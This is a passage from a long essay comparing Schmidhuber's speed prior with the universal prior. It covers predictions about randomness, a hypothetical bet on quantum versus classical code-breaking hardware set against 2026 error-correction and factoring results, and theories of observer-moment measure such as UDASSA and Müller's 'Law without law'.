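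This agrees with the results of Filan and colleagues, who show that S_Kt gives a random n-bit string a probability of at least 2^(−n) divided by a polynomial in n, so the objection does not apply to S_Kt. S_Kt still makes slow generators unlikely, so someone who uses it should expect anything that looks random to be either truly random or the output of a fast generator.

The list came close to S_Kt in 2000. In a follow-up question on 19 December, someone asked why Schmidhuber used FAST and suggested an alternative that runs every program for 2^i steps in phase i, whatever its length. A program that needs t steps would then first finish in phase log₂ t. Schmidhuber's formula would give it a weight of about 2^(−ℓ)/t, which is its weight under S_Kt. Schmidhuber rejected the alternative because, unlike FAST, it doesn't compute each universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe,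 up to a constant factor. The alternative is very slow, since phase 10 alone would run more than 2^1000 programs.

The question also described a computer that duplicates itself whenever it reads a new bit and so follows both possibilities at once. A speed prior based on that machine would satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate without implying that chance is pseudorandom. Schmidhuber answered that his paper assumes no machines more powerful than Turing machines, and that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, which he did not think were needed to explain the world.

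The main question is whether chance takes computing time. A program that reads n random bits can run in 2^n different ways. If the Great Programmer has to compute them all, the work grows by a factor of about 2^n, and S lowers the total weight of these runs accordingly. If the programmer can toss a coin for each bit and compute only the resulting run, this extra work disappears.

Schmidhuber prefers to compute them all because a source of true randomness would leave part of the world unexplained. That is a reason to dislike random worlds, but it doesn't show that they are improbable. Someone who wants only to penalise slow programs can use S_Kt.

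### What would count as evidence?

Evidence could affect the dispute about randomness, unlike the fork between A and B. With the numbers above, a short, fast generator almost certainly exists under S and has about a one in a thousand chance of existing under M. Finding one would favour S over M by about a thousand to one. It would favour S over S_Kt to a similar degree if the generator takes about as long as reading random bits.

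A failed search would be much weaker evidence. Schmidhuber points out that the second billion binary digits of π look random although a very short program prints them. Missing data can also hide a pattern. The pattern in 1, 2, 3, …, 100 is obvious, but it is much less obvious if only 7, 19, 54, 57 remain. He had no upper limit on how long a systematic search would take, and he accepted that the universe's program might somehow prevent its inhabitants from finding the generator. In 2000 he suspected that nobody had found such a pattern because nobody had looked for it systematically.

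The prediction also depends on what the agent does with the missing weight. Suppose the record so far is a random string. Under S, each further copied bit divides a program's weight by 4. The bit has two possible values, so the total weight of all copying programs halves. After 100 more bits, 2^(−100) of that total remains. A program that copies the record and then prints a fixed pattern has to encode the pattern only once. If this takes 20 extra bits, the program keeps 2^(−40) of the weight.

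An agent who compares whole continuations of 100 bits should therefore expect a pattern. If the agent instead rescales the probabilities after every bit, it should give nearly even odds to 0 and 1, because either value of the next bit reduces the probability by the same factor of 4. Schmidhuber compares whole histories, as his claim about physics requires.

### The cost of using the wrong prior

If an agent can't tell which prior is right, it can ask which mistake would be worse. Both speed priors start from the same programs as M and only reduce their weights, so M(x) is at least as large as S(x) and S_Kt(x) for every record x. M's total log loss is therefore never greater than either speed prior's.

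This comparison is slightly unfair, because the speed priors lose weight to the possibility that the record ends. If we rescale a speed prior so that another bit always follows, it can do better than M. But M dominates the rescaled prior too, by a theorem in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, so M's total log loss can be higher by at most K bits, where K is the length of the shortest program for the rescaled prior. That program only has to run FAST and do some arithmetic, so K should be fairly small.

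The opposite mistake can lead to a much larger loss. Suppose the shortest program for a sequence is 100 bits long and takes n³ steps to print n bits. M's total loss is at most 100 bits. Under S_Kt, the program's weight guarantees only that the loss is at most 100 + 3 log₂ n bits, or about 160 bits after a million observations. If the program's running time doubles with every bit and no faster program exists, this bound grows by one bit per observation, which is no better than guessing each bit at random.

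On some sequences, the speed priors predict no better than guessing. Both priors are computable, so for each one Putnam's method yields a computable sequence on which that prior loses about one bit or more at every step, while M's total loss stays below a fixed limit.

This asymmetry favours M over a long run of predictions, but it is less useful at a single fork. Suppose nearly all of A's and B's computation went into producing the past record. M gave that record a probability of about 2^(−100) and S_Kt gave it about 2^(−140), so their losses so far are 100 and 140 bits. If B's continuation now appears, M loses another 20 bits. M's total is still lower, at 120 bits against 140, but an agent who relied on M would have given odds of about a million to one against what happened. The guarantee applies to the total loss, and the agent might have had far more at stake on this observation than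 on all the earlier ones.

### Mixing the priors

An agent who is unsure between M and S_Kt could average them, giving each a weight of one half. Sterkenburg proves that the log loss of such a mixture exceeds that of any component by at most −log₂ of the component's initial weight. Over the whole record, the mixture's loss is therefore at most 1 bit more than that of a component with a weight of one half, and at most 7 bits more than that of a component with a weight of 1%.

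Since S_Kt(x) is never larger than M(x), the average of the two always lies between half of M(x) and M(x). At the fork, the average gives almost the same prediction as M, because the past record was 2^40 times as probable under M as under S_Kt, which leaves S_Kt with almost no weight in the mixture. The agent would follow S_Kt only if it had initially given M a weight of less than about one in a trillion. This seems a strong argument for ending up near M, whatever one thinks of the speed prior.

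But on a long record, much of M's advantage can come from the missing weight, which is the probability S_Kt gave to the record ending earlier. A defender of S_Kt who never meant to predict an end would first rescale it to remove that probability. If the rescaled version had predicted the past as well as M did, the mixture would still give each prior a weight of one half. At the fork, M gives A a probability close to 1 and the rescaled S_Kt gives B a probability close to 1, so the mixture gives each continuation about 50%.

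A mixture of M and a rescaled speed prior is itself a universal prior, on a different reference machine. This machine reads one random bit. If the bit is 0, it runs the old machine on the remaining bits, and if it is 1, it uses them to draw a string from the rescaled speed prior. The probability that its output begins with x is half of M(x) plus half of the probability that the rescaled prior gives x. Giving the speed prior a weight of one half therefore amounts to choosing a reference machine, and is just as hard to justify.

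In the long run, the mixture favours M. M's log loss never exceeds the rescaled speed prior's by more than K bits, so M's weight in the mixture never falls much below 2^(−K). The speed prior's weight has no such lower limit, and it goes to zero on a sequence built by Putnam's method.

### Neth's dilemma

A mixture that contains M is as uncomputable as M, so an actual agent has to replace M with something it can compute. Suppose it runs FAST and adds up 2^(−ℓ) for every program it has found that fits the record. B first finishes in phase 140 and A in phase 150, so the agent's estimate of M favours B from phase 140 to phase 149. In phase 150, after about a thousand times as much work, the estimate favours A by a million to one.

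Two agents trying to approximate M would make opposite predictions if one stopped at phase 145 and the other at phase 155. The second can't be sure of its answer either, because a 90-bit program that needs 2^70 steps wouldn't appear until phase 160 and might agree with B. An agent who uses M has to allow for shorter, slower descriptions that it hasn't found, whereas in the model of Herrmann and Schmidhuber, an agent who uses S can treat the best description so far as practically final.

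Neth sees a dilemma here for anyone who defends M. The different versions of M converge as evidence accumulates, but nobody can compute them, and the approximations an agent can compute need not converge.

One could try to restore convergence by accepting only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. Neth replies that these approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences from the start, which is the kind of assumption M was supposed to avoid.

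Another possible answer is that M is the agent's real prior and the approximations are only tools for estimating it. Neth doubts that this is possible, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. Neth's doubt seems right for an agent at the fork. If the agent stops at phase 145 and bets on B, it is hard to see how it was acting on M, which favours A.

The dilemma gives the speed priors an advantage that the comparison of losses leaves out. An agent who adopts S_Kt can, given enough time, compute its own prior to any accuracy, so there is no second, ideal prior that might contradict it. But the agent has to assume that slow processes did not produce its data. Any computable prior requires some assumption of this kind, and this one is at least explicit. The advantage is mostly theoretical because computing S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, so a real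 agent would have to approximate it too.

An agent can still mix predictors it can compute. Sterkenburg's bound holds for any list of predictors, so an agent could combine a practical version of the speed prior with three approximations to M with different time limits. With equal weights, the mixture would lose at most 2 bits more than the best of the four. But a mixture of computable predictors is also computable, so Putnam's method produces a sequence the mixture can't learn. The mixture can also favour A only if one of its predictors runs long enough to find A, so the agent must do the extra computation before it knows whether a program like A exists.

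## Would the choice of prior change a bet on a quantum computer?

A working quantum computer could be a real case of the fork between programs A and B. An ordinary computer stores bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores qubits, which can be in a combination of both states, and an exact description of n qubits can take 2^n numbers. An ordinary computer that tracks all these numbers does twice as much work for every extra qubit. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers in far fewer steps than any method known for ordinary computers. A quantum computer large enough to run it on current keys could break much of today's encryption, including the widely used RSA system.

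Schmidhuber predicts from the Speed Prior, S, that no quantum computer will work well. The universal prior, M, doesn't support that prediction, so two people who use different priors might invest in different machines.

### Why S makes quantum computers improbable

Schmidhuber's 2000 list of predictions does not say that quantum computers will fail. Dai treated this as a consequence of the speed prior in January 2002, and Schmidhuber later predicted it himself in a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*. He reasons that a quantum computer able to break codes would need too many computing resources in "interfering parallel universes", so the speed prior gives it a low probability.

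We can restate this with two programs for our world. Program A follows the laws of quantum mechanics exactly, tracking all 2^n numbers whenever someone runs n qubits. Program B adds a rule that makes large quantum computations fail, which saves that work. The two programs produce the same history until somebody attempts a large quantum computation. If the extra rule takes 100 bits, M gives A 2^100 times as much weight as B. S_Kt gives B more weight than A once the quantum computation would multiply the total running time by more than 2^100, and S does so once the factor exceeds 2^200.

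How many qubits that takes depends on how many steps the reference machine needs to compute the world's history up to a given point. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. If all the ordinary matter in the observable universe had worked at that limit since the Big Bang, it would have performed about 10^122 operations, or 2^405. If computing the history took that many steps, simulating 300 qubits would add almost nothing to the total. S_Kt would begin to favour B at roughly 500 qubits, and S would do so at roughly 600. By most estimates, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes more than a thousand nearly error-free qubits, so under either speed prior the attempt should fail.

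The base amount of computation could also be far smaller, for instance if the program computes only the parts of the world that somebody observes. The priors would then disagree at fewer qubits. Schmidhuber gives no number of qubits at which quantum computers should stop working, which makes his prediction hard to refute.

The argument also assumes that a program has to simulate the quantum computer, when it only has to produce the right answer. A third program, C, could detect that a machine in its world is running Shor's algorithm, factor the number by an ordinary method and print the result. Factoring a 2,048-bit number this way is usually estimated to take about 2^112 steps, which is negligible next to 2^405. C would have to be longer than A, because it needs a way to detect a quantum computation among the other events in its world. It is probably longer than B too, since "large computations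 fail" seems a simpler rule. But nobody has written either rule down, so nobody knows how much S favours B over C.

In the lecture, Schmidhuber makes an exception for adiabatic quantum computers, which solve a problem by slowly changing the forces on a physical system, and for quantum computers that simulate other quantum systems. He thinks both kinds may work nicely. This exception is hard to defend in general, because a sufficiently flexible adiabatic machine can do whatever a universal quantum computer can with only a moderate slowdown, and simulating an arbitrary quantum system is about as hard as running an arbitrary quantum program. The exception makes sense only for systems that an ordinary computer could also simulate efficiently.

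### How long will the universe last?

Schmidhuber's other prediction is about how long the universe will last. Under S, it has at most an even chance of reaching the next phase of FAST, which is about twice as long. If the base computing time grows in proportion to the age of the universe, the universe has at most an even chance of reaching twice its present age. More generally, Schmidhuber puts the chance that it will last 2^n times longer than it has so far at no more than 2^(−n).

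The estimate depends on how the base number of computing steps grows with the universe's age. If it grew with the square of the age, doubling the age would take four times as many steps, and the chance of the universe lasting that long would be at most about one in four. If the early universe was much harder to compute than the later one, the universe could become many times older with relatively few extra steps. Schmidhuber mentions both complications, but guesses that our universe is among the fastest to compute, with a constant number of steps for each bit of its history. He accepts that nobody can verify the prediction about its duration.

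The prediction also requires treating the missing weight as the chance that the record ends, instead of rescaling to remove it. The prediction about quantum computers doesn't depend on this choice, because it compares two continuations of the same length, one in which the machine works and one in which it fails.

For ordinary plans, the prediction about how long the universe will last makes almost no difference. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. If we treat Schmidhuber's upper limit as the exact probability, the chance that the universe ends within the next hundred years is about 1 in 140 million. That lowers the expected value of a $4 million payment due in a century by about three cents. The prediction would matter to someone comparing plans that pay off over tens of billions of years.

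The Serious Science lecture supports the 1/t penalty behind both predictions by observing that most of the data on a person's computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, and very little took days. But people choose what to run on their computers and have to wait for the results, so the pattern reflects their limited patience. It supports a claim about the whole universe only if whatever computes the universe is under similar pressure.

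### The bank's key

Dai illustrated the disagreement with a business decision. Suppose that cracking a bank's encryption key is worth $4 million to you, and you can build either a quantum computer for $2 million or an ordinary (classical) computer for $3 million to do it. Dai expected a believer in the speed prior to choose the classical computer, because they would think the quantum one very likely to fail. A believer in the universal prior should expect both to work and choose the quantum computer because it is cheaper.

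The classical computer brings a guaranteed profit of $1 million. If the quantum computer works with probability p, its expected profit is (4p − 2) million dollars, which is more than $1 million only if p is greater than 3/4.

Now suppose you can first buy a perfect test of whether the quantum computer would work. With probability p it would, and you build it for a profit of $2 million. Otherwise you build the classical one for a profit of $1 million. Your expected profit is (1 + p) million dollars, before subtracting the price of the test. If p is below 3/4, you would have built the classical computer without the test and earned $1 million, so the test is worth p million dollars. If p is above 3/4, you would have built the quantum computer anyway, and the test is worth 3(1 − p) million dollars.

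| Chance that the quantum computer works | Better choice without a test | Expected profit without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−40) | classical | $1,000,000 | under a thousandth of a cent |
| 0.1 | classical | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.75 | either | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| 0.9 | quantum | $1,600,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.99 | quantum | $1,960,000 | $30,000 |

The test is worth most to someone close to the threshold. Someone at 2^(−40) would gain too little from it to justify reading the result.

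The threshold is a little lower if you have time for a second attempt. If the quantum computer fails, it still pays to spend $3 million on the classical one, because the key is worth $4 million, though you would lose $1 million overall. The expected profit of this plan is (3p − 1) million dollars, which beats building only the classical computer when p is above 2/3.

The probability p depends on whether physics allows large quantum computers and whether the engineers can build this one. M makes only the first probable. If the engineers have a 70% chance of success when physics allows it, and there is time for only one attempt, a believer in M should buy the classical computer, just as a believer in S would. The choice between M and S changes the decision here only if the engineers' chance is above 75%.

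Another difficulty with Dai's example is that a classical computer that costs $3 million can crack this key, so a program like C could produce the quantum computer's answer with about the same amount of computation. A believer in the speed prior who bets against the quantum computer has to believe that the world's program either simulates it in a way that takes much more computation or doesn't produce the right answer. The bet would test the priors more cleanly if the key were far beyond any classical computer, but then there would be no classical option to choose.

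### Would a small experiment settle it?

Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer on the list, replied on 11 January 2002 that which prior is right is an empirical question. He said you could build a small quantum computer and see if it works. If it does, that suggests the universal prior is true, and if it doesn't, the speed prior.

Dai answered that a firm believer in the speed prior wouldn't bother with the experiment. If somebody else's quantum computer appeared to work, the believer would dismiss it as a hallucination and go on acting as if quantum computing were impossible. Dai attributed this reaction to Schmidhuber's view and asked Schmidhuber to correct any misreading. Dai's own view treats a prior as a measure of how much one cares about each universe. On that view, the believer acts the same way because they care very little about the slow-to-compute universes, which are the ones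 where quantum computers work. Dai's message says "fast-to-compute" here, but the argument only works with "slow-to-compute".

By contrast, a believer in M who gives the fast universes a small but significant weight has a reason to run the experiment. The result lets this person choose a different computer in each kind of universe. With p at 0.99, as in the table, the result is worth up to $30,000.

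Even a believer in S should buy a quantum computer after enough independent reports of success. Suppose p is 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, and the chance of a false report of success, whether from hallucination, fraud or error, is one in a million. After one report, a false report is still about a million times more likely than a working computer. After a second, independent report, the odds are about even, which is below the threshold of 3/4. After a third, a working computer is about a million times more likely, so the believer should buy one.

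So Dai's answer is right about a single report but not about an unlimited number of them, unless the reports share a common cause, such as a hallucination that lasts for years or a program that systematically fakes successes. It is therefore important to choose a result that is hard to fake. The bank's key is a poor choice because the bank made it by multiplying two primes, so the world's program has already produced those primes and could copy them into the quantum computer's output. A large number generated by throwing dice would be better, because nobody has ever known its factors, and anyone could still check the answer by multiplying.

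Finney's proposal has a more serious problem: a small quantum computer is a very imperfect test of a large one, while the table assumes a perfect test. Twenty qubits take about a million numbers to describe, and a laptop can simulate them. Programs A and B both let such a machine work, so its success wouldn't help us tell which of them runs our world. If it failed, we would first suspect an engineering fault under either prior.

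### What if the reference machine is a quantum computer?

Dai had already raised a more basic objection in December 2000. A quantum Turing machine can compute some strings much faster than a classical one, so S seems to depend on which kind of machine we use to measure time. If we use a quantum machine, a world with working quantum computers takes little more time to compute than a world without them, and the prediction that they will fail no longer follows. The prediction also doesn't follow if we use the self-duplicating computer that Dai described in the same message.

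Schmidhuber rejected endless duplication and also replied that quantum physics does not require a machine more powerful than a Turing machine. This reply does not address the quantum machine. A quantum Turing machine can compute only what a classical one can eventually compute, but it needs fewer steps for some problems. That would make no difference to M, but it makes a large difference to a prior that divides weight by the number of steps. A faithful simulation of quantum physics appears to take exponentially longer on a classical machine, and the prediction depends on that running time.

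Schmidhuber's view that the choice of machine makes no essential difference to S holds only if simulating one machine on another slows the computation by at most a constant factor. As far as anyone knows, no constant bounds the slowdown when a classical machine simulates a quantum one. For 1,000 qubits, the direct method of simulation is slower by a factor of about 2^1000, which no change in compiler length could offset.

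A classical reference machine is probably simpler than a quantum one, but simplicity is a reason to prefer short programs, and it doesn't tell us which steps take the Great Programmer little time. One could also choose the kind of computer that we know can exist, but we learn which computers can exist by building them, so that reason can't decide the bet in advance. If large quantum computers turn out to work, someone who measures time by what our own physics allows should use a quantum reference machine, and S on that machine would not have predicted that they would fail.

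Dai's objection therefore seems right. The prediction follows from S and the assumption that the reference machine is classical, and Schmidhuber gives no independent reason to assume a classical machine rather than a quantum Turing machine.

An agent that is unsure about the reference machine should also be less extreme in its bet. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a quantum reference machine, and the engineers are sure to succeed if physics allows it. Then p is about 0.1, even if the probability of success under a classical reference machine is only 2^(−40). The agent should still buy the classical computer, but a perfect test is now worth $100,000 instead of a tiny fraction of a cent.

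### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Qubits are easily disturbed, so engineers spread the information of one qubit, called a logical qubit, over several physical qubits to find and correct errors. Adding physical qubits helps only if each is reliable enough, because each one can also introduce errors.

Researchers at the company Quantinuum have measured how quickly errors fall as a logical qubit gets larger. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored one logical qubit in three codes of increasing size and checked it for errors in repeated cycles:

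| Physical qubits used | Logical errors per million cycles |
|---|---|
| 13 | about 550 |
| 37 | about 38 |
| 73 | about 5 |

Each increase in code size cut the error rate by a factor of about 12 on average. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported the lowest rate as a record. That rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9. The team also tested operations between two logical qubits, but only in the two smaller codes, because the processor, Helios, doesn't have enough qubits for the largest.

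*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports another Quantinuum experiment on the same 98-qubit processor. The logical qubits made fewer errors than unprotected ones, even with no bad runs discarded. In a third project, with the bank JPMorganChase, the company ran algorithms for optimisation and linear equations on error-corrected qubits. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the largest optimisation run used 12 logical and 97 physical qubits but did not establish error protection for the whole computation.

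Larger counts of logical qubits can be misleading. The company Infleqtion ran 30 of them on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code can only detect errors, not correct them, so runs with a detected error have to be thrown away.

Progress with Shor's algorithm itself is much slower. Bagourd, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2025) review it in *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms*. Researchers at IBM factored 15 in 2001, and 21 was factored in 2012. An attempt at 35 in 2019 succeeded only 14% of the time. Bagourd and colleagues warn that many reports of factoring larger numbers used circuits that already contained information about the factors.

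Bagourd and colleagues also tested the quantum part of the algorithm on a 133-qubit IBM processor. They counted how often the output fell close to the values Shor's algorithm predicts. For 15, the rate was 36%, against 26% for random outputs, and for 21 it was 24% against 17%. Both differences were far too large to be luck. For 35, the result depended on a number the user picks at the start. One choice gave a weak signal, and the other gave 18.3% against 17.0%, which didn't pass their test.

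Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, maintains that nobody has factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. The disagreement with Bagourd and colleagues over 21 matters little for the bet, since both numbers are trivial to factor. *Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits* (2026) describes factoring much larger numbers, but with a different method, which reads the answer from the energy levels of a circuit. A six-digit number has at most 20 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the record for classical computers is 896 bits.

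Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break real keys have fallen much faster than the hardware has grown. Bagourd and colleagues cite one estimate of 20 million physical qubits for a 2,048-bit RSA key and a later one of less than a million. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a still lower figure for attacks of practical importance. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Londe (2026) calculates that about 23,000 cat qubits, a different kind of hardware, could break a 2,048-bit key in 3.14 days if they never flip between 0 and 1 by accident. If they flip about once an hour, the number rises to about 45,000.

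A large quantum computer might also threaten some of the newer encryption designed to resist it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI at Anthropic, for problems that underlie some of these systems. The algorithm takes too many steps to be practical on a machine that could run Shor's algorithm, though Aaronson expects that such step counts can often be reduced.

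### What does this show about S?

The error-correction results count against one version of Schmidhuber's prediction, in which quantum computers start to fail as soon as they have a few dozen qubits. In Lavasani and colleagues' experiment, errors became rarer as the code grew from 13 to 73 qubits, and the researchers found no sign of errors linked over long periods. If a hidden rule made larger systems fail, one might expect the opposite.

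The tests provide much less evidence about a rule that depends on computing time. They used only Clifford operations, a limited set of quantum operations that a classical computer can simulate quickly even for very many qubits. Simulating these 73 qubits therefore doesn't require computing with 2^73 numbers, and the world's program would save almost no computing time if these experiments failed.

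A more relevant experiment, by IBM and its partners, is reported in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026). They ran a 64-qubit circuit with 314 operations outside the Clifford set. Known shortcuts for simulating the circuit classically fail because it has so many of these operations and is long enough to entangle its qubits strongly. The processor produced about 1,400 samples in 14 minutes, and the researchers judged that current classical methods could not reproduce them. This judgement can change. Others simulated an earlier published version of the experiment in about 159 hours of computing time on a graphics processor. The new version closes off the shortcut they used.

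The world's program could simulate such a run by tracking 2^64 numbers through the circuit's 2,336 two-qubit operations. This would take about 2^75 steps, which adds almost nothing to a base running time of 2^405 steps. Even if the base running time were negligible, S_Kt would have favoured failure only if the extra rule in program B took fewer than about 75 bits, and S only if it took fewer than about 38. So the experiment rules out only those versions of the prediction that combine a very short rule with a very short base running time.

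A believer in S could also question whether the computation was correct. Martiel and colleagues show that the quantum state matched the intended one with a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be perfect, but this bound relies on assumptions about how errors occur in their device. They also discarded all but about 4 in 10,000 runs because a check had detected an error. The share of usable runs shrinks as circuits grow, so this method can't reach the sizes at which the priors clearly disagree.

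A clear test would need several hundred logical qubits with nearly perfect operations of every kind. If such a machine worked, and S had given this a probability of 2^(−40), S would incur 40 bits of log loss on that one observation. If M and S had predicted the past equally well, an agent who had started with equal confidence in both would then favour M by about a trillion to one. S could still be used as a prior, because it would still give some weight to programs that let the machine work, including slow ones like A and shortcuts like C.

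If progress stalled instead, that would be only weak evidence against M, since large machines can fail for many ordinary reasons. Only a particular kind of failure would support S, such as errors that appear just when a computation becomes hard to simulate and that persist however much the hardware improves. Nobody has reported such a pattern.

In December 2026, both priors lead to the same bet. No quantum computer on sale can break a key that a bank would use, so p is close to zero for a machine delivered today, whatever the laws of physics allow. The choice of prior matters only for someone who is investing in a future machine and is otherwise more than 75% confident in its engineers.

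## How does a prior over programs become an expectation about oneself?

The bet on a quantum computer compared two histories of the world, and the comparison didn't depend on who was observing. But some questions about the future stay open even when we know the world's whole history. Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of the watchman while he sleeps. One of the two men wakes in a red room and the other in a blue room. A program for this world computes both rooms, so knowing the program doesn't give the watchman a probability of seeing red.

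Three main proposals turn a prior into such a probability. The record rule applies the prior to everything the agent has observed. The absolute rule treats the agent's present moment as a random draw from all the moments of all observers. The third proposal, from the physicist Markus Müller, doesn't assume an external world and takes the probabilities of an observer's next experience as the basic law of nature.

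### Conditioning on one's own record

Let x be everything the watchman has observed so far. By the record rule, the chance that he observes y next is M(xy)/M(x). An agent who prefers a speed prior replaces M with S or S_Kt. This is the formula the watchman used for the pump, except that x now covers his whole life so far.

A program that prints x usually computes a world, finds the watchman in it and outputs what he sees. After the copying, two men have the same past, so the program also needs an instruction for which one to follow. If the two instructions take one bit each, M gives an even chance of red. If the instruction for red takes five bits and the one for blue six, the chance of red is 2/3.

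The chance of finding oneself in a given situation depends on both the number of copies in it and how easy each copy is to describe. Suppose 1,024 copies of a man wake in blue rooms and one copy wakes in a red room. If one bit is enough to pick out the red room, each blue room might need 11 bits, one for the color and ten for which blue room it is. The red room then has a relative weight of 1/2, and the blue rooms together have 1,024 × 2^(−11), which is also 1/2. If all 1,025 rooms were equally easy to describe, the chance of red would be 1 in 1,025.

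A practical weakness of the record rule is that it needs the whole record, and people forget most of what they have seen.

### The absolute rule

The absolute rule uses only the present moment. It is usually called UDASSA, for the universal distribution (M) plus the "absolute self-selection assumption". In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney extends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that you should reason as if you were a randomly selected observer. Finney applies it to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any perceptible change. The chance of being a particular observer-moment is proportional to its measure, which here is the weight M gives to its pattern.

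To show how a world contributes to this measure, Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, imagines a man who is eating chocolate ice cream and listening to Beethoven's Fifth on his 30th birthday. Someone scans his brain and keeps only the data that matter for the experience. One program computes the man's world, in which his neurons are faint traces in an enormous mass of data. A second program, the locating program, contains the place and time of the brain and the details needed to recognise a neuron firing, and it prints the data for that moment. Finney credits Dai with the formula for how much this world adds to the measure of the moment:

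2^(−(n+m))

Here n is the length in bits of the world program and m is the length of the locating program. The total measure is the sum over all worlds that contain the moment, including worlds that differ from ours only in a distant galaxy.

Finney estimates that about 300 bits are enough to locate a brain-sized piece of space. This is about right, because the observable universe has room for roughly 4 × 10^83 one-litre volumes, so choosing one takes 278 bits. Choosing a tenth of a second from the universe's 13.8 billion years takes another 62. Finney thinks the whole locating program could be shorter than 1,000 bits. The data for the moment would surely fill gigabytes, so a program that stored them directly would need billions of bits. If these estimates are right, almost all of the moment's measure comes from programs that compute a world and then locate the moment in it.

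The formula also keeps a program that only counts from dominating our expectations. This program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and eventually prints a number that encodes the man with his ice cream. It is one of the shortest programs there are, so if its full weight went to every moment it prints, we should all expect to be numbers in its output. But nothing in the output distinguishes the right number from the others, so the locating program has to contain the number itself. That makes m as long as the description of the moment, and the counting program adds almost nothing to the moment's weight. The same argument applies to a crystal, in which someone selective enough could find atomic vibrations that match any brain.

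Each copy of a mind adds to its measure, because it is another place where the program can locate that mind. The computer's size and speed also matter, since a mind is easier to locate on a large, slow computer than on a small, fast one.

The rule affects where in history we should expect to be. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, predicts that there will not be vastly more people in the entire future than are alive today, and that there are not vastly more aliens than humans. Otherwise a randomly drawn moment would probably belong to a future person or an alien.

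### The many-worlds problem

Finney's estimate of 300 bits assumes that the world has a single history. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. The world program can be short because it doesn't have to specify any outcomes, but the locating program has to find the right branch, and the world may split every nanosecond or more often. Finney guesses that a given moment occupies about one part in 2^(2^100) of such a world. Specifying its location would take far more bits than storing the moment directly, so a many-worlds universe would contribute almost nothing to our measure.

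Finney, who credits this objection to Dai as well, found no solution he liked. He suggested that many-worlds physics might be false and that most of our measure might come from worlds with a single history. The world program would then have to contain either a short pseudorandom generator or all the random outcomes. He also suggested that a surprisingly large share of the branches might contain us.

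The problem is probably smaller than he thought. Suppose an atom in another galaxy either decays or doesn't. Both branches contain the same man with the same ice cream. Specifying one branch takes an extra bit, which halves its weight, but the man is in both branches, so their weights add up to the original. Dai had used the same kind of cancellation to defend random worlds against Schmidhuber.

Only the splits that affected the moment add to the length of the locating program. If the man remembers the results of 1,000 coin tosses, that program needs about 1,000 bits to find a branch with those results. A program that stored the moment directly would have to contain the same results, so it wouldn't save those bits. Finney's total of under 1,000 bits is therefore much too low for a person whose memories depend on many chance events, but a many-worlds universe can still supply most of that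 person's measure.

This answer works for M but not for S. Under S an extra bit divides the weight by 4, so the two branches together have half the weight the single branch had before the split. Every split reduces the moment's measure, even one in a distant galaxy that the man will never hear about.

### From moments to futures

The absolute rule gives each moment a measure, but it doesn't determine which moments belong to the same life. Suppose the machine copies the watchman at midnight and then copies the copy at one o'clock, so that there are three men at two o'clock. Before midnight, what probability should the watchman assign to being the original at two?

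If he thinks of midnight as a fork with two equal branches, the answer is 1/2, because nothing happens to the original after midnight. If the three moments at two o'clock have equal measure and he could turn out to be any of them, the answer is 1/3. The measures don't determine which answer is right, because they contain no information about which later moments continue which earlier ones. The absolute rule therefore gives no distribution over one's future experiences.

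Under the record rule, if the program follows one man and reads a bit each time he is copied, M gives the original a probability of 1/2 and the other two men 1/4 each. S penalises the second bit more heavily, so it gives the original 2/3. The exact figures depend on the reference machine, because another program could wait until two o'clock and then choose among the three men.

Finney knew that something had to connect the moments. In a message to Dai's list in May 2005, he suggested that an agent should consider the future moments it identifies with and weight them by their measure. He also noted that a moment can have several pasts, because two observers merge when they forget whatever distinguished them. But the agent's choice of which moments to identify with is then an extra assumption, and it determines the answer in the case of the three men.

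A strict follower of the absolute rule can say that there is no fact about which man the watchman will become. The watchman can still decide whether to enter the copying machine by comparing the moments each choice would produce, but he would have to give up asking which room he will see. Measure then looks less like a probability and more like how much he cares about each moment.

### Müller's theory

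*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) starts from a link between successive moments, which the absolute rule lacks. It represents an observer's state as a finite string of bits, x, containing everything the observer remembers and perceives, consciously or not. The next state is either x0 or x1, and the chance of each is its probability under M, rescaled so that the two chances add up to 1.

The calculation is the same as for the record rule, apart from the rescaling, but the interpretation is very different. On the usual view, a world determines what the watchman will see, and M is his best guess about it. Müller assumes no such world and treats the probabilities from M as the law. These probabilities hold whether or not anyone can calculate them. For example, an insect that walks over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall even though it has no beliefs about probability.

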